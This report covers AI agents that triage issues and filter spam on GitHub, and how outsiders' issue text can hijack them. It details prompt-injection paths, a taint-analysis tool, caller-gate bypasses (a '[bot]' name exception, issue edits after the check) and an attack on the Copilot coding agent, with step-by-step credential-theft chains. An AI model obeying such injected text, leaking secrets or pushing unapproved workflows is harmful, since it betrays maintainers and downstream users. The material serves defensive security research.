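# AI agents that triage issues and detect spam on public repositories: exposure to hostile submissions

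## How a stranger's issue reaches an AI agent

An issue triage agent is a language-model system that sorts the reports people file against a software project. It labels them, looks for duplicates and ranks them by urgency, and in some projects it also answers or closes them. Most of the published evidence concerns the hosting platform GitHub, where anyone with an account can write the text the agent reads. A few submitters want to mislead the agent or take it over.

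An issue is a public discussion thread in a repository, where a project keeps its code. People use issues to track bugs, enhancements and other requests, according to GitHub's *Creating an issue*. By default, any GitHub user can open an issue in a public repository, according to Imperial College London's *Using GitHub Issues*. The person who opens it writes a title and a body. Project members can then add labels ("bug", "low priority"), assign a colleague, and close the thread when the work is finished or no longer matters.

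Since June 2026, administrators have been able to override that default with a setting that restricts issue creation to collaborators with write access, the people trusted to change a project's code (GitHub, 2026). In August, GitHub's *Triage role can bypass issue creation restrictions* (2026) announced that holders of the triage role, a lower level of access for trusted helpers who sort issues, could also file issues when the setting is on. The setting is off by default. One reason to leave it off is that a newcomer's first useful contribution might be a bug report, as Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026) points out.

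Opening an issue requires an account. Security reports often call the attacker in these cases "unauthenticated", meaning that the person has no role in the project. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) refers just as loosely to "anonymous users" who post issues. The attacker in its threat model is someone who submits content through public interfaces and cannot push to the main branch, read secret variables or act as an administrator. "Outsider" is a plainer word for someone who has an account on the platform but no role in the project. Maintainers can block the account afterwards, but nobody in the project has vetted its owner.

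### The work that projects hand over

Triage is the first review of incoming issues. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) separate it from two later stages in *Copilot or Culprit?*, a study of 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects. During triage, maintainers ask reporters for missing information and check for duplicates. During validation, they try to reproduce the failure and read the relevant code. During resolution, they recommend fixes and review patches. Spam control is also part of triage, because someone has to catch advertisements, support questions filed as bugs, and repeated reports of the same crash before others spend time on them. Later steps depend on these decisions about whether an issue is spam or a duplicate, which label it gets, and what priority it has.

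Before language models, Mozilla and GNOME built formal triage systems because most of their incoming bug reports needed filtering, according to GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*. The volume has since grown. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, collected every public issue and pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) that appeared on GitHub from June to September 2026. The monthly total rose from 18.9 million in June to 22.0 million in July, 24.8 million in August and 29.4 million in September, an increase of 55 per cent. These figures combine issues with pull requests and cover the whole platform, so they are a poor guide to the queue at any one project.

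*Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world* (Wiles, 2026), a maintainer's account, argues that the work of writing a contribution used to filter submissions, and that without this filter popular projects now face a "slop tsunami". *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a Linux Foundation survey found the problem worst on large projects, whose maintainers rank burnout as their top concern. Maintainers also face ordinary spam. In December 2025 GitHub began hiding the notifications that spam triggers, which cleared nearly 6 million of them.

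*To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026), a study of projects' policies on generative AI, identifies triage effort as the problem when issues arrive, since AI makes a report look plausible without making it easier to act on. NewPipe bans AI-written issue text because it considers such text long and lacking in critical information. Zig's maintainers complain that GitHub's own Copilot issue composer turns a user's simple explanation into a "multi-paragraph monologue" with false details added. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, finds that the issues his project still receives often include an AI-generated analysis. In a worse case, a mentor quoted in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) described someone who opened a nonsense issue and then submitted an AI-generated "fix" that deleted large blocks of working code.

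Bug reports involving AI have become more common and more likely to be confirmed. Liu and colleagues found AI involvement in 0.7 per cent of bug reports in 2024 and 8.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, though the true share is likely higher because they could count only use that someone disclosed or suspected in the discussion. Over the same period, the share of AI-involved reports that maintainers confirmed, among those they ruled on, rose by almost five percentage points a quarter. At the data-transfer tool curl, the rate of confirmed vulnerabilities fell below 5 per cent before the project ended its bug bounty in January 2026, then recovered to about 16 per cent by April. By October, curl's maintainer was describing the difficulty as "high volume, high quality".

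Better reports still need sorting, partly because many can describe the same flaw. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, called its security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people kept finding the same flaws with the same tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). A mailing list is not an issue tracker, but triage agents are also used to spot duplicates. Maintainers have begun to use AI in their replies too. Liu and colleagues found AI involvement in 0.07 per cent of maintainer replies in 2024 and 3.40 per cent in 2026. GitHub's *Confidential comments on repository security advisories* notes that agent automations "increasingly label, type, assign, and close issues", and describes a feature that lets people review those changes before they take effect.

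### One issue, from submission to label

An example in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is useful because it is so ordinary. It is simplified from the issue labeller in openai/codex, the public repository of OpenAI's coding agent.

An outsider submits an issue with a title and a body. GitHub records an event, a notice that something has happened in the repository, along with data that includes the title and body. A workflow is a file in the repository's .github/workflows/ folder that lists which events should start which jobs. The event that starts a workflow is its trigger. The labeller's trigger is the opening of an issue, so an outsider can start the process without any action by a project member.

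A job is a sequence of steps that run on one machine, the runner. Each step either executes shell commands or uses a reusable component, which GitHub calls an action. An agentic action runs a language model with tools. Anthropic publishes claude-code-action, OpenAI publishes codex-action and Google publishes run-gemini-cli. The tools might let the model read files, execute commands, post comments or apply labels, depending on the action and how the project configures it.

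The job also holds credentials. One is the workflow token (GITHUB_TOKEN), a temporary pass that lets the job read or change the repository within the permissions the workflow sets. Others are secrets, stored credentials that the project makes available to particular jobs. The labeller needs at least one secret, an OpenAI API key, to use the model. Another job in the same repository may hold a token for publishing packages to users. An agent may be able to access a credential even if nobody puts it in the prompt. Isbarov and colleagues found that actions/checkout, the component that workflows use to copy the repository onto the runner, writes the workflow token into a configuration file inside that copy. The token is encoded in base64, which anyone can decode, so an agent that can run shell commands may be able to read it.

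The maintainers wrote a template in the workflow file for the prompt, the text that the model receives. The template contains an instruction to choose labels for the issue, slots for the issue's title and body, and a final request for a list of labels in JSON, a structured text format. When the workflow runs, GitHub fills the slots with the raw text that the outsider typed. This text can include HTML comments, which GitHub never displays on the page, so a maintainer who reads the issue in a browser may see less of it than the model receives.

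The model then either calls a tool, so that the agent itself acts on the repository or the runner, or returns text that a later script acts on. Wang and colleagues call these routes Prompt-to-Agent and Prompt-to-Script. The codex labeller uses Prompt-to-Script. The model's final message becomes an output of the first job, a second job extracts the label names from it, and a short script runs a GitHub command that adds each label to the public issue.

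No person reviews anything between the submission and the labels. A project could instead require a maintainer to approve each run, and Isbarov and colleagues accept that withholding approval would stop every attack they tested. But then the agent would not process that contribution, and somebody would again have to read every new issue first, which is the work the project wanted to avoid. An agent may also have more access than a person doing the same job. GitHub's triage role lets a person sort issues without write access to the code, while an agent may run with a token that can write to the repository and a shell on the runner.

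Existing counts allow only an estimate of how common this arrangement is. In September 2026 Isbarov and colleagues searched GitHub's code and found roughly 30,300 workflow files that refer to Claude Code Action, 2,200 that refer to Codex Action and 1,600 that refer to Gemini CLI Action. These counts include uses other than triage, such as code review and test repair, and may include workflows that nobody runs any more. An earlier collection by Wang and colleagues covered a wider range of AI-assisted actions and held 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories, including 5,212 workflows that used claude-code-action. The difference between 5,212 and 30,300 suggests fast growth, but the two teams gathered their files differently, so the figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

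### Why the model may obey the issue

In a prompt injection, a model follows text in the material it is processing as if its operator had written it. Here, the attacker puts the text in an issue, where the model will read it later. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker never talks to the model.

An issue might describe a believable crash and then add a sentence telling the labelling agent that the maintainers have already reviewed the matter and want a particular label. A conventional program that stores issue titles in a database keeps each title in a separate field and, if written carefully, never executes it. Nakibly and Babo explain that a language model instead receives instructions and data in the same stream of tokens (the word fragments that models process) and has no reliable way to tell them apart. The maintainers' request to choose labels and the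 outsider's sentence about an earlier review are both English prose in one document. A heading such as "Issue body" is more text of the same kind, so it helps only to the extent that the model treats what follows as data.

Prompt injection differs from an older attack called script injection, in which an outsider gets a fragment of working code into a command. The injected code must be valid in a programming language, and escaping a few special characters can stop it. Wang and colleagues stress that an attack on an agent needs only to influence it through the meaning of the text. A defender therefore has no special characters to escape.

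A triage agent that ignored everything in an issue that sounds like an order would do its job badly. Liu and colleagues count reproduction steps among the seven elements they use to judge whether a bug report is complete, and those steps are instructions to install a certain version, run a command or open a file. The agent has to understand these instructions, and in some projects follow them, while declining others that look much the same. Isbarov and colleagues observe that the newest models increasingly resist instructions in the body of an issue or pull request. But training has only made models tend to resist, and an attacker who can file issues for free can keep trying different wordings.

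The damage from a successful injection depends on what the agent can access and do. Isbarov and colleagues use the "lethal trifecta" test, which the software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2025. It says an agent is dangerous when it combines exposure to untrusted content, access to private data and a way to communicate with the outside. A triage agent meets the first condition by definition, and it meets the second whenever its job holds a token or secret that the agent can access. The third is easy to overlook because it doesn't require an open internet connection. An agent that can comment on a public issue can post a stolen credential there, where the attacker can read it. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the theft, at least by that route. When all three are present, an outsider's issue can be the first step in a much longer attack, as it was for users of the coding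 tool Cline in February 2026.

The trifecta describes the conditions for data theft, so Isbarov and colleagues overstate its scope when they call it the precondition for prompt injection attacks. An outsider who wants a spam report to pass as genuine, or a serious bug to land at the bottom of the queue, needs only an agent that reads the submitted text and a project that acts on the agent's decisions. The attack works even if the agent has no access to secrets and no way to send them out.

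## How issue text turns into actions

The issue labeller in openai/codex contains a Prompt-to-Agent path, through the agent's tools, and a Prompt-to-Script path, through the script that acts on the model's reply. A mirror of OpenAI's *Issue Labeler* preserves the full file as it stood in April 2026. That file includes several safeguards that are missing from the simplified version Wang and colleagues use.

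### The codex labeller in detail

The workflow has two jobs. The first, gather-labels, starts when anyone opens an issue or someone adds the label "codex-label" to an existing one. It copies the repository onto the runner and starts Codex with a workflow token that can only read the repository's contents. The allow-users setting is "*", which admits every GitHub user.

Under the prompt's rules, the model must assign exactly one of three issue types (bug, enhancement or documentation). It should also add one of five product areas and any of 14 topics, such as authentication or rate limits, where they apply. The issue's number, title and body follow these rules, and this is where the outsider can influence the model on both paths.

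On the Prompt-to-Agent path, the influence takes effect inside this first job. Codex can run commands and edit files, so if a sentence in the issue leads it to do something other than choose labels, it can act immediately with whatever access the job has. That access is modest here because the token can't write to the repository and the workflow keeps the action's default security settings. According to OpenAI's *codex action*, those defaults are the "workspace-write" sandbox mode and the "drop-sudo" privilege setting. OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* recommends "drop-sudo" to protect the API key. Other projects give the agent more access. In December 2025 the security company Aikido described workflows in which issue text could lead an agent to call GitHub's issue-editing command.

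The Prompt-to-Script path continues into the second job, apply-labels, whose token can write to issues. Codex's final message has to be a JSON object with one field, a list called "labels". The second job's script checks that the message is an object containing a list, converts each item to a string, and passes every string to `gh issue edit` as a label to add, and the issue text's influence takes effect when that command runs.

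Splitting the work between two jobs protects the project because the agent never holds the token that can write. But the second job acts on the agent's reply with a permission that the first job lacked. The required JSON format doesn't restrict the reply to the 22 labels listed in the prompt. It accepts any string, and the script never compares the reply with the list. A successful injection could therefore request any label the project uses, including one that maintainers keep for themselves. Checking the reply against the list would prevent this, though an outsider might still get a feature request labelled as a bug.

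A hostile issue can cause the labeller to mislabel only that issue, because the issue number in the final command comes from GitHub's record of the event. An example workflow that Google published for run-gemini-cli instead took the number from the model's reply, and Wang and colleagues found that one issue could cause the workflow to relabel another.

GitHub publishes instructions for a labeller that uses no model. It runs on every new issue, has permission to write to issues, and calls the same `gh issue edit` command. An outsider can start that workflow too, but a maintainer wrote the label into the file in advance, so nothing in the issue can change it.

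### Why quoting doesn't help

Issue text can also cause script injection in a workflow. Workflow files use placeholders, written `${{ }}`, for values such as an issue's title. GitHub replaces each placeholder with its value before the shell reads the script. If a maintainer puts the title placeholder inside a shell command, the shell cannot distinguish the outsider's text from the maintainer's and may run part of the title as code. GitHub's *Script injections* warns about this and tells maintainers to treat fields such as titles and bodies as untrusted.

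Script injection can occur in an AI workflow without involving the AI. GitHub Security Lab found this flaw in PraisonAI, whose action for running Claude Code pasted the issue's title and body directly into a shell script. The shell could have run code injected through either one, even if no model read the issue. The lab reported the flaw in August 2025, and the project fixed it in December.

To prevent this, GitHub (2023) recommends in *How to secure GitHub Actions workflows* storing an untrusted value, such as an issue title, in an environment variable and putting quotation marks around the variable in the script. The shell then treats the whole title as one piece of text, whatever punctuation it contains. GitHub gives the same advice in the documentation for CodeQL, its code-scanning tool.

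Storing the issue title in an environment variable does not stop a model from obeying it, because the model still receives the same text. The documentation for *agentic actions auditor*, a tool from the security firm Trail of Bits for auditing these workflows, calls this route "the most commonly missed attack vector". In its example, a Gemini workflow stores the issue title in an environment variable. The prompt contains no visible placeholder, so a reviewer who searches for placeholders finds nothing wrong.

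The codex labeller's second job passes each label to the command as a separate quoted argument, so the shell doesn't interpret punctuation in a label as code. The job still applies whatever labels the model chose.

| | Script injection | Prompt-to-Agent | Prompt-to-Script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where influence enters | A placeholder in a script | The prompt | The prompt |
| Where it takes effect | The shell or other interpreter | The agent's tool calls | The later script that acts on the reply |
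| What the outsider has to write | Valid code | Text that sways the model | Text that sways the model |
| What quoting achieves | Prevents the attack | Nothing | Stops the reply from running as code, but not from choosing the action |

### One template, many copies

GitHub's collection of starter workflows included one that made both mistakes. The file, summary.yml, asked a model to summarise each new issue in one paragraph and then posted the summary as a comment. The last command inserted the model's reply through a placeholder between single quotation marks. Wang and colleagues explain that a single quotation mark in the reply would end the quoted text early, and the shell would read the rest as commands. An outsider who could influence the wording of the summary might therefore be able to run code on the runner, in a step that held a token with permission to write to issues. Even a harmless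 summary containing the word "doesn't" could have broken the command, because an apostrophe is the same character.

The file already stored the reply in an environment variable, but the command didn't use that variable. GitHub corrected the command in late February 2026, so the reply no longer runs as code. The reply still appears as a public comment, so an outsider may still influence what the project's automation posts.

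Projects that had copied the old file didn't receive the correction. Wang and colleagues found the earlier version in 93 workflows, which accounted for 18 per cent of their study's alerts. This explains why the name summary.yml appears so often in their results, including in seven of the 26 cases where maintainers replied.

### A model with no tools

The summary workflow used actions/ai-inference, a component that sends a prompt to a model and returns text. The model can't run commands, edit files or call GitHub. Components like this are more common than agentic ones. Of the 1,033 AI-related actions that Wang and colleagues examined, 572 call a model without giving it tools, and 160 run an agent.

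A model's plain text reply is harmless if a person reads it and decides what to do, but it becomes unsafe when a script acts on it unchecked. The workflow in GitHub's tutorial *Automate your project with GitHub Models in Actions* uses a model to judge whether a bug report contains enough information to reproduce the problem. A script then posts the model's reply as a comment on the issue, unless the reply is the word "pass". The script reads the reply from an environment variable, which avoids script injection, but an outsider who can steer the model can still suppress the request for more information or influence the comment.

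Spam control often has the same structure. GitHub (2025) announced an AI moderator that scans new issues and comments for spam, link spam and AI-generated text, then labels them and can hide them. In the same announcement, GitHub recommends ai-inference as a template that projects can adapt for their own automation. Two of the workflows that Wang and colleagues reported to maintainers were projects' own AI moderators, moderator.yml in OWASP/mastg and spam-guard.yml in OmniBlocks/scratch-gui. Both used ai-inference and had a Prompt-to-Script flaw, which the projects fixed.

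### Tracing the paths automatically

Wang and colleagues built TaintAWI to find these flaws across thousands of projects. It reads workflow files without running them and uses taint analysis, which marks every value an attacker can control as tainted and follows those values through a program to see whether they reach anything dangerous. The analysis needs three lists.

- **Sources** are the values an outsider can write, such as issue titles and bodies, comments, pull request descriptions, branch names and commit messages.
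- **Sinks** are the places where tainted text can do something. For Prompt-to-Agent, the sink is the prompt of an action that gives a model tools. For Prompt-to-Script, it is a later operation that changes something, such as `gh issue edit` or `git push`.
- **Guards** are checks that keep outsiders from reaching the agent. They may be settings of the action, like allow-users, or conditions in the workflow, like a rule that only collaborators can start the job.

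TaintAWI first converts each workflow into a graph whose nodes are values and steps, and whose edges show where data can flow and which step can follow which. The graph has to cross job boundaries because a reply often leaves one job as an output and enters the next as a variable. TaintAWI then applies the five rules below, where τ(v) = ⊤ means that the value v is tainted and u ⇝ v means that data can flow from u to v.

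1. Every source is tainted: if u is a source, τ(u) = ⊤.
2. Taint follows data: if τ(u) = ⊤ and u ⇝ v, then τ(v) = ⊤.
3. If a tainted value reaches the prompt of an agentic action, there is a Prompt-to-Agent path.
4. If a tainted value reaches the prompt of any AI action, every model-written output of that action is tainted.
5. If a tainted output flows into a sink in the later workflow, there is a Prompt-to-Script path.

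Only the fourth rule is new. Ordinary taint analysis marks a variable as tainted when it contains some of the attacker's text, but that text can influence a model's reply without appearing in it. For example, when the codex labeller returns "bug", the word comes from the list in OpenAI's own instructions, but the issue may have determined the choice. TaintAWI can't determine whether it did, so it treats every reply to a tainted prompt as tainted, which deliberately overstates the outsider's influence.

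In the codex labeller, the issue title and body are sources. They flow into the prompt of an agentic action, and the third rule reports this flow as Prompt-to-Agent. The fourth rule marks the agent's final message as tainted. That message flows through the job output into a variable and then into `gh issue edit`, and the fifth rule reports this flow as Prompt-to-Script.

TaintAWI then checks for guards. It doesn't count an allow-users setting of "*", which excludes nobody. It also doesn't count a prompt that tells the model to ignore injected instructions, because the same model has to interpret that prompt and the attack together. Of the 881 workflows with a path, 362 had effective guards that blocked it, which left 519 alerts.

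### What the search found

Wang and colleagues ran TaintAWI on all 13,392 workflows in their collection. They reviewed all 519 alerts by hand and judged 496 exploitable, a precision of 95.6 per cent. Other people had already reported 153 of the 496, but these remained unfixed. The other 343 were previously unknown.

The untrusted text came from an issue title or body in 86.5 per cent of the 496 cases, a pull request's title or body in 10.1 per cent, and a comment or review in 4.8 per cent. Some workflows had more than one source. In 78.8 per cent of cases, the tainted path led to an operation that writes to GitHub, such as labelling or commenting, and in 61.9 per cent it led to a shell command or a tool.

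Prompt-to-Script appeared in 419 cases (84.5 per cent) and Prompt-to-Agent in 103 (20.8 per cent), with 26 cases showing both. That leaves 393 cases with only a Prompt-to-Script path, the same as the number involving actions/ai-inference (79.2 per cent). These must be the same workflows, because ai-inference gives the model no tools and so can't produce a Prompt-to-Agent case. Most Prompt-to-Script cases therefore come from one component. Among workflows that run an agent with tools, every confirmed case had a Prompt-to-Agent path, and only about a quarter also had a Prompt-to-Script path.

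The rates for individual actions vary widely. Each rate below is the number of confirmed cases divided by the number of workflows in the study that used that action.

| Action | Workflows in the study | Judged exploitable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ai-inference | 795 | 393 | 49% |
| run-gemini-cli | 244 | 31 | 13% |
| claude-code-base-action | 227 | 20 | 9% |
| codex-action | 492 | 14 | 3% |
| claude-code-action | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |

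Of the five actions, only the bottom two have a built-in caller gate, a check on who is allowed to trigger the agent. This probably explains much of the gap, so the gap doesn't show that agents with tools are safer than plain text models.

Wang and colleagues found their workflows by searching for references to known actions. This method misses workflows that start an agent in other ways, which make up a growing share of new ones. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) traced agent workflows through the histories of more than 196,000 active repositories. Dedicated actions from the AI vendors accounted for 73.9 per cent of newly detected agent workflows in the second quarter of 2025, but only 42.1 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. In that later quarter, 27.6 per cent called an agent directly from the command line, and 26.6 per cent used GitHub Agentic Workflows,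 a system that generates workflow files from plain-language descriptions. *GHAgentCI* also classified 34.4 per cent of the 9,265 current agent workflows as triage, based on an automated guess at each workflow's task.

Static analysis tools that read only the workflow file could also easily miss attacks on an agent that receives just an issue number and fetches the text itself while it runs. The model still reads the outsider's words, but the file may not show this. Wang and colleagues recommend this design as safer than pasting the issue into the maintainers' instructions, provided that the agent can use only constrained commands.

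### How other scanners compared

Wang and colleagues ran four existing tools on the same workflows. Prompt Injection Scanner and Aikido's OpenGrep rules look for risky patterns in AI workflows. ARGUS and CodeQL are general taint analysers for GitHub workflows, and the team gave them TaintAWI's list of prompts to treat as sinks.

| Tool | Alerts | Confirmed cases covered, of 496 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection Scanner | 2,079 | 78 |
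| CodeQL | 1,486 | 76 |
| OpenGrep rules | 1,658 | 73 |
| ARGUS | 831 | 66 |
| TaintAWI | 519 | 496 |

The other tools found no Prompt-to-Script cases, because they stop at the prompt and have no rule for the model's output. When Wang and colleagues turned off TaintAWI's rule for model output, its coverage fell from 496 to 103.

The comparison favours TaintAWI, however, because the 496 cases all came from its own alerts, so it was bound to cover all of them. The other tools had some chance of finding the 103 Prompt-to-Agent cases, and they covered between 64 and 76 per cent of those. To look for cases that TaintAWI had missed, the team sampled 400 alerts that only the other tools had raised, and found 13 genuine ones. If that sample is representative, the thousands of alerts outside it probably contain dozens more. A project that relies on one of the older scanners should still expect many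 false alarms and no warning about scripts that act on a model's reply.

### What "exploitable" means

A case counted as exploitable if the reviewers agreed that an outsider's text could reach a sink under the study's threat model. In that model, an attacker can use only a project's normal collaboration channels, such as issues and comments. The team did not attack each live repository. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some paths may be hard to exploit in practice because a secret is unavailable, the workflow fails when it runs, or a third-party action behaves in an undocumented way.

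The judgement also leaves open whether the model would follow the injected text. Isbarov and colleagues ran attacks on real GitHub workflows in temporary repositories, and only 14 of the 69 attack channels they tried worked. Sandboxes and network restrictions blocked some of the others. When they placed instructions in the body of an issue or pull request, six of the nine models they tested resisted every attack. They ran each attack only five times, however, and calculate that five failures out of five are compatible with a success rate of up to 43 per cent per attempt.

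The 496 cases could still cause harm despite these results. The live tests included attempts to steal credentials, which require an agent to do something conspicuously wrong, but an attack on a Prompt-to-Script labeller only requires the model to choose a different word than it otherwise would. The count is best read as the number of workflows in which only the model's judgement determines whether an outsider's text leads to an action.

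Many of those workflows may do little or nothing. Wang and colleagues prioritised for disclosure the 187 previously unknown cases whose repositories had at least one GitHub star or successful workflow run. The other 156, nearly half of the new cases, apparently had neither.

### What happened when maintainers were told

Of the 187 prioritised cases, 102 were in repositories with no private channel for reporting a vulnerability. Describing the flaw in an ordinary issue would have made it public, so Wang and colleagues withheld the technical details and first asked the maintainers to set up a private channel. They reported the other 85 through GitHub's security advisories, email or whatever route the project offered.

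They had received 26 replies when they wrote the paper. Maintainers had fixed 21 cases and accepted three more as valid. The results list the other two, the codex labeller and Google's example workflow, only as "acknowledged", although the paper notes elsewhere that Google has since updated its file. Two of the fixed cases are in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities: the issue triage workflow of nnUNet, a medical-imaging project, and a workflow in InternLM/xtuner that passed comments to Claude.

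The paper gives a total of more than 130,000 GitHub stars for the fixed or accepted cases. That total includes 75,373 stars from openai/codex, where the report had only been acknowledged. Without the two acknowledged cases, the total is about 57,000. Of the 26 replies, 11 concerned workflows in repositories with fewer than ten stars.

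## Who can set the agent running

Issue text can steer an agent only if the agent runs, so a project can protect itself with a caller gate, which limits who can start it. The vendor can build a gate into the agentic action, or the maintainers can write one into their workflow file.

### What the gates check

A write-access gate lets only people who can already change the project's code start the agent. Both claude-code-action and codex-action apply this rule by default, according to Anthropic's *Security* and OpenAI's *Security*. When an event starts the workflow, claude-code-action checks whether the actor, the account that caused the event, can write to the repository, and stops if it can't.

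An allowlist admits accounts by name. Both actions have separate lists for people and bots. OpenAI's list of custom bots doesn't accept "*", so maintainers have to name each bot. Anthropic's equivalent, allowed_bots, does accept it.

An author-association gate uses GitHub's record of how the author of an issue or comment relates to the project. One workflow from OpenWrt, which makes an operating system for routers, starts Claude on a pull request only if an owner, member or collaborator comments "/claude". A note in the file describes these people as users with write access, but the condition doesn't check for this, and a collaborator may have only the triage role, which doesn't include write access.

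A label gate starts the agent after someone applies a particular label, so it's only as strict as the rules on who can apply labels. People with the triage role can apply them. A project can also require a maintainer to approve each run.

### Why triage projects open the gate

Triage agents are meant to process issues from people outside the project, but those people can't start the agent if it requires write access. Anthropic's example triage workflow therefore set allowed_non_write_users to "*", which lets anyone start the agent. According to a comment beside the setting, triage requires it if users without write access create issues. The codex labeller's allow-users setting serves the same purpose. With access open, the agent can label an outsider's bug report within minutes, even when every maintainer is asleep. Some projects also opened access by copying the example, according to *Poisoning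 Claude Code* by the security researcher RyotaK (2026).

Anthropic marks the setting as risky and advises projects to use it only for workflows with "extremely limited permissions", such as issue labelling. RyotaK disputes that labelling is safe. A hijacked agent with permission to write to issues can tamper with other people's issues, and the job has to hold an Anthropic API key, which is itself worth stealing. The action also used to post a summary of each run on a public page, so an agent with no other way to send data out could leak a secret there. Anthropic has since turned the summary off by default.

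In February 2026, *Add non-write users check workflow* (OctavianGuzu, 2026) added an automatic check for Anthropic that looks for pull requests introducing or changing the setting and posts a comment asking for a security review. Having reported around 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system and run commands, RyotaK advises against using the setting at all.

Most AI-assisted actions leave it to maintainers to restrict who can trigger them. Wang and colleagues found that only 21 of 1,033 offered a check on who triggered them. The total includes 301 actions that turned out not to use a language model, but the share is still below 3 per cent without them. Of the ten actions that appeared in at least 100 workflows, only claude-code-action and codex-action offered such a check.

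Few maintainers fill the gap themselves, as a breakdown of the 881 workflows with a tainted path shows.

| Where the effective guard was | Workflows | Share of 881 |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the action | 306 | 34.7% |
| Only in the workflow file | 27 | 3.1% |
| In both | 29 | 3.3% |
| Nowhere | 519 | 58.9% |

Only 56 workflows had a guard that their author wrote, while 335 were protected by one built into the action. Wang and colleagues conclude that vendors should ship actions with a guard on by default. The figures support this, since maintainers mostly seem to keep whatever protection they are given. But a guard counted as effective only if it kept outsiders from reaching the agent. Some guarded workflows may therefore belong to projects that wanted an assistant for their own members, so the 362 guarded workflows can't be read as examples of safe public triage.

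The study also assumed that the built-in gates worked, because it excluded flaws in the actions' own code. The gate in claude-code-action had such a flaw until January 2026.

### An account name ending in "[bot]"

The function that checked for write access in claude-code-action made an exception for GitHub Apps, which are automated programs with their own accounts. If the actor's name ended in "[bot]", the function approved it without checking its permissions. RyotaK explains that this seemed reasonable because administrators choose which apps to install on a repository, so an app that acts there is usually one they trust.

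But anyone can create a GitHub App, and an app can open an issue in any public repository, even one where it isn't installed. An attacker could create an app, install it on their own repository, and use the resulting token to open an issue in the target project. The suffix would get the issue through the gate, and the agent could then read the attacker's text.

The action has two modes, and only agent mode was open to this attack. Tag mode responds when someone mentions @claude, and it also checked with GitHub that the account belonged to a human. Agent mode, which triage workflows use, runs a prompt that the maintainers wrote in advance, and it lacked this additional check.

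RyotaK used the triage workflow in anthropics/claude-code, the public repository for Claude Code, to show what could follow. The agent fetched each issue with a tool. RyotaK wrote an issue description that looked like an error message from that tool, so Claude took the fetch to have failed and ran the commands in the description to recover. Those commands could read the job's environment variables, which held credentials, and Claude could then publish the credentials by updating the issue. (Microsoft (2026) separately found a way to reach secrets through the same action's file-reading tool.)

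With two of the stolen values, an attacker could request a signed statement from GitHub identifying the attacker as the workflow. Anthropic's server would exchange that statement for a token with write access to the repository's code. A similar workflow ran in claude-code-action's own repository, so an attacker could have changed the action and reached the projects that depend on it. Projects that had pinned the action to an exact earlier version would not have been affected. RyotaK's report includes a test commit made through the flaw but mentions no real attack that used the bot exception.

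RyotaK reported the problem on 12 January 2026. Three days later, ashwin-ant (2026) merged Anthropic's repair, a pull request titled *fix: add checkHumanActor to agent mode*. Its description gave a different reason for the change: some users had been banned because automated runs followed one another too quickly, and rejecting bots would stop this. A maintainer who read it would have had no reason to think that strangers had been able to start the agent.

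The repair also broke a legitimate AI review workflow used by developers who test Linux kernel patches. A bot started the workflow, and the developers had never listed that bot as allowed. Four days after the merge, one of them wrote that they had "unknowingly relied on the bug" and added the missing setting.

Agent mode now rejects bots unless a project lists them, but Anthropic warns that this mode doesn't check the permissions of listed bots. A project that sets allowed_bots to "*" is therefore as exposed as it was before, because any app that anyone creates can start the agent.

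### An issue edited after the check

A caller gate runs shortly before the agent reads the issue. If someone can edit the issue in between, the agent can receive text that was not there when the gate ran. Security researchers call this kind of flaw "time of check to time of use".

RyotaK's second attack exploited this gap by combining two workflows in one repository. One was a triage workflow that anyone could trigger, and its token could edit issues. The other was the standard Claude assistant, which responded only to people with write access and could obtain a much more powerful token.

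1. The outsider opens an issue that leads the triage agent to include its workflow token in the public run summary.
2. The outsider waits until a trusted user opens an issue that mentions @claude.
3. The outsider uses the stolen token to rewrite that issue before the assistant fetches it.
4. The gate checks who opened the issue and finds a trusted user, so the assistant treats the outsider's text as a trusted request.
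5. The assistant then leaks the credentials that give write access to the code.

An attacker would have had little time, because the workflow token expires when the triage job ends. Still, the attack shows why an open triage agent can endanger a gated one. RyotaK notes that attackers were exploiting variants of the open-gate misconfiguration before the report came out in June 2026.

Anthropic had fixed parts of the editing problem before RyotaK's report. Version 1.0.3 of *Claude Code Action* began to ignore comments edited after the trigger, and another change made the action use the title recorded at the trigger. After the report, Anthropic extended the rule to edited issues. It rated RyotaK's findings 7.8 out of 10 for severity and paid $4,800 in total. The fixes took several rounds between February and April because RyotaK kept finding ways around them, and they were complete by version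 1.0.94.

### What the maintainer saw and what Copilot received

GitHub released its Copilot coding agent in public preview on 19 May 2025. When a maintainer assigns an issue to Copilot, it writes the code, pushes it to a new branch and opens a pull request. An outsider can file an issue but can't assign it, so outsiders can't start the agent themselves. Adnan Khan's *Copilot or Coconspirator* describes an attack that didn't require stealing a token, because people can edit the issues they open.

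In Khan's attack, the attacker files an ordinary feature request. The maintainer reads it, finds nothing wrong and assigns it to Copilot. Within seconds, the attacker edits the issue to add instructions, and Copilot reads the edited version. The attacker then restores the original text and deletes the revision from the issue's history. The maintainer couldn't have found the hostile instructions before assigning the issue, even by retrieving the raw text through GitHub's API, because they didn't exist yet.

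BoostSecurity's *Split-Second Side Doors* describes an independent discovery of the same flaw and puts the gap at about three seconds. A script can watch for the assignment and make the edit in that time.

Khan hid the extra instructions in the query string of a web address, the values after the question mark. The instructions told Copilot to add a workflow that would run on incoming pull requests with access to the repository's secrets. GitHub required a person with write access to approve any workflow run that Copilot triggered, but this rule didn't cover runs that other people triggered. Once Copilot had pushed the new workflow to its branch, the attacker could open a pull request against that branch. The workflow would then start without approval and expose the secrets.

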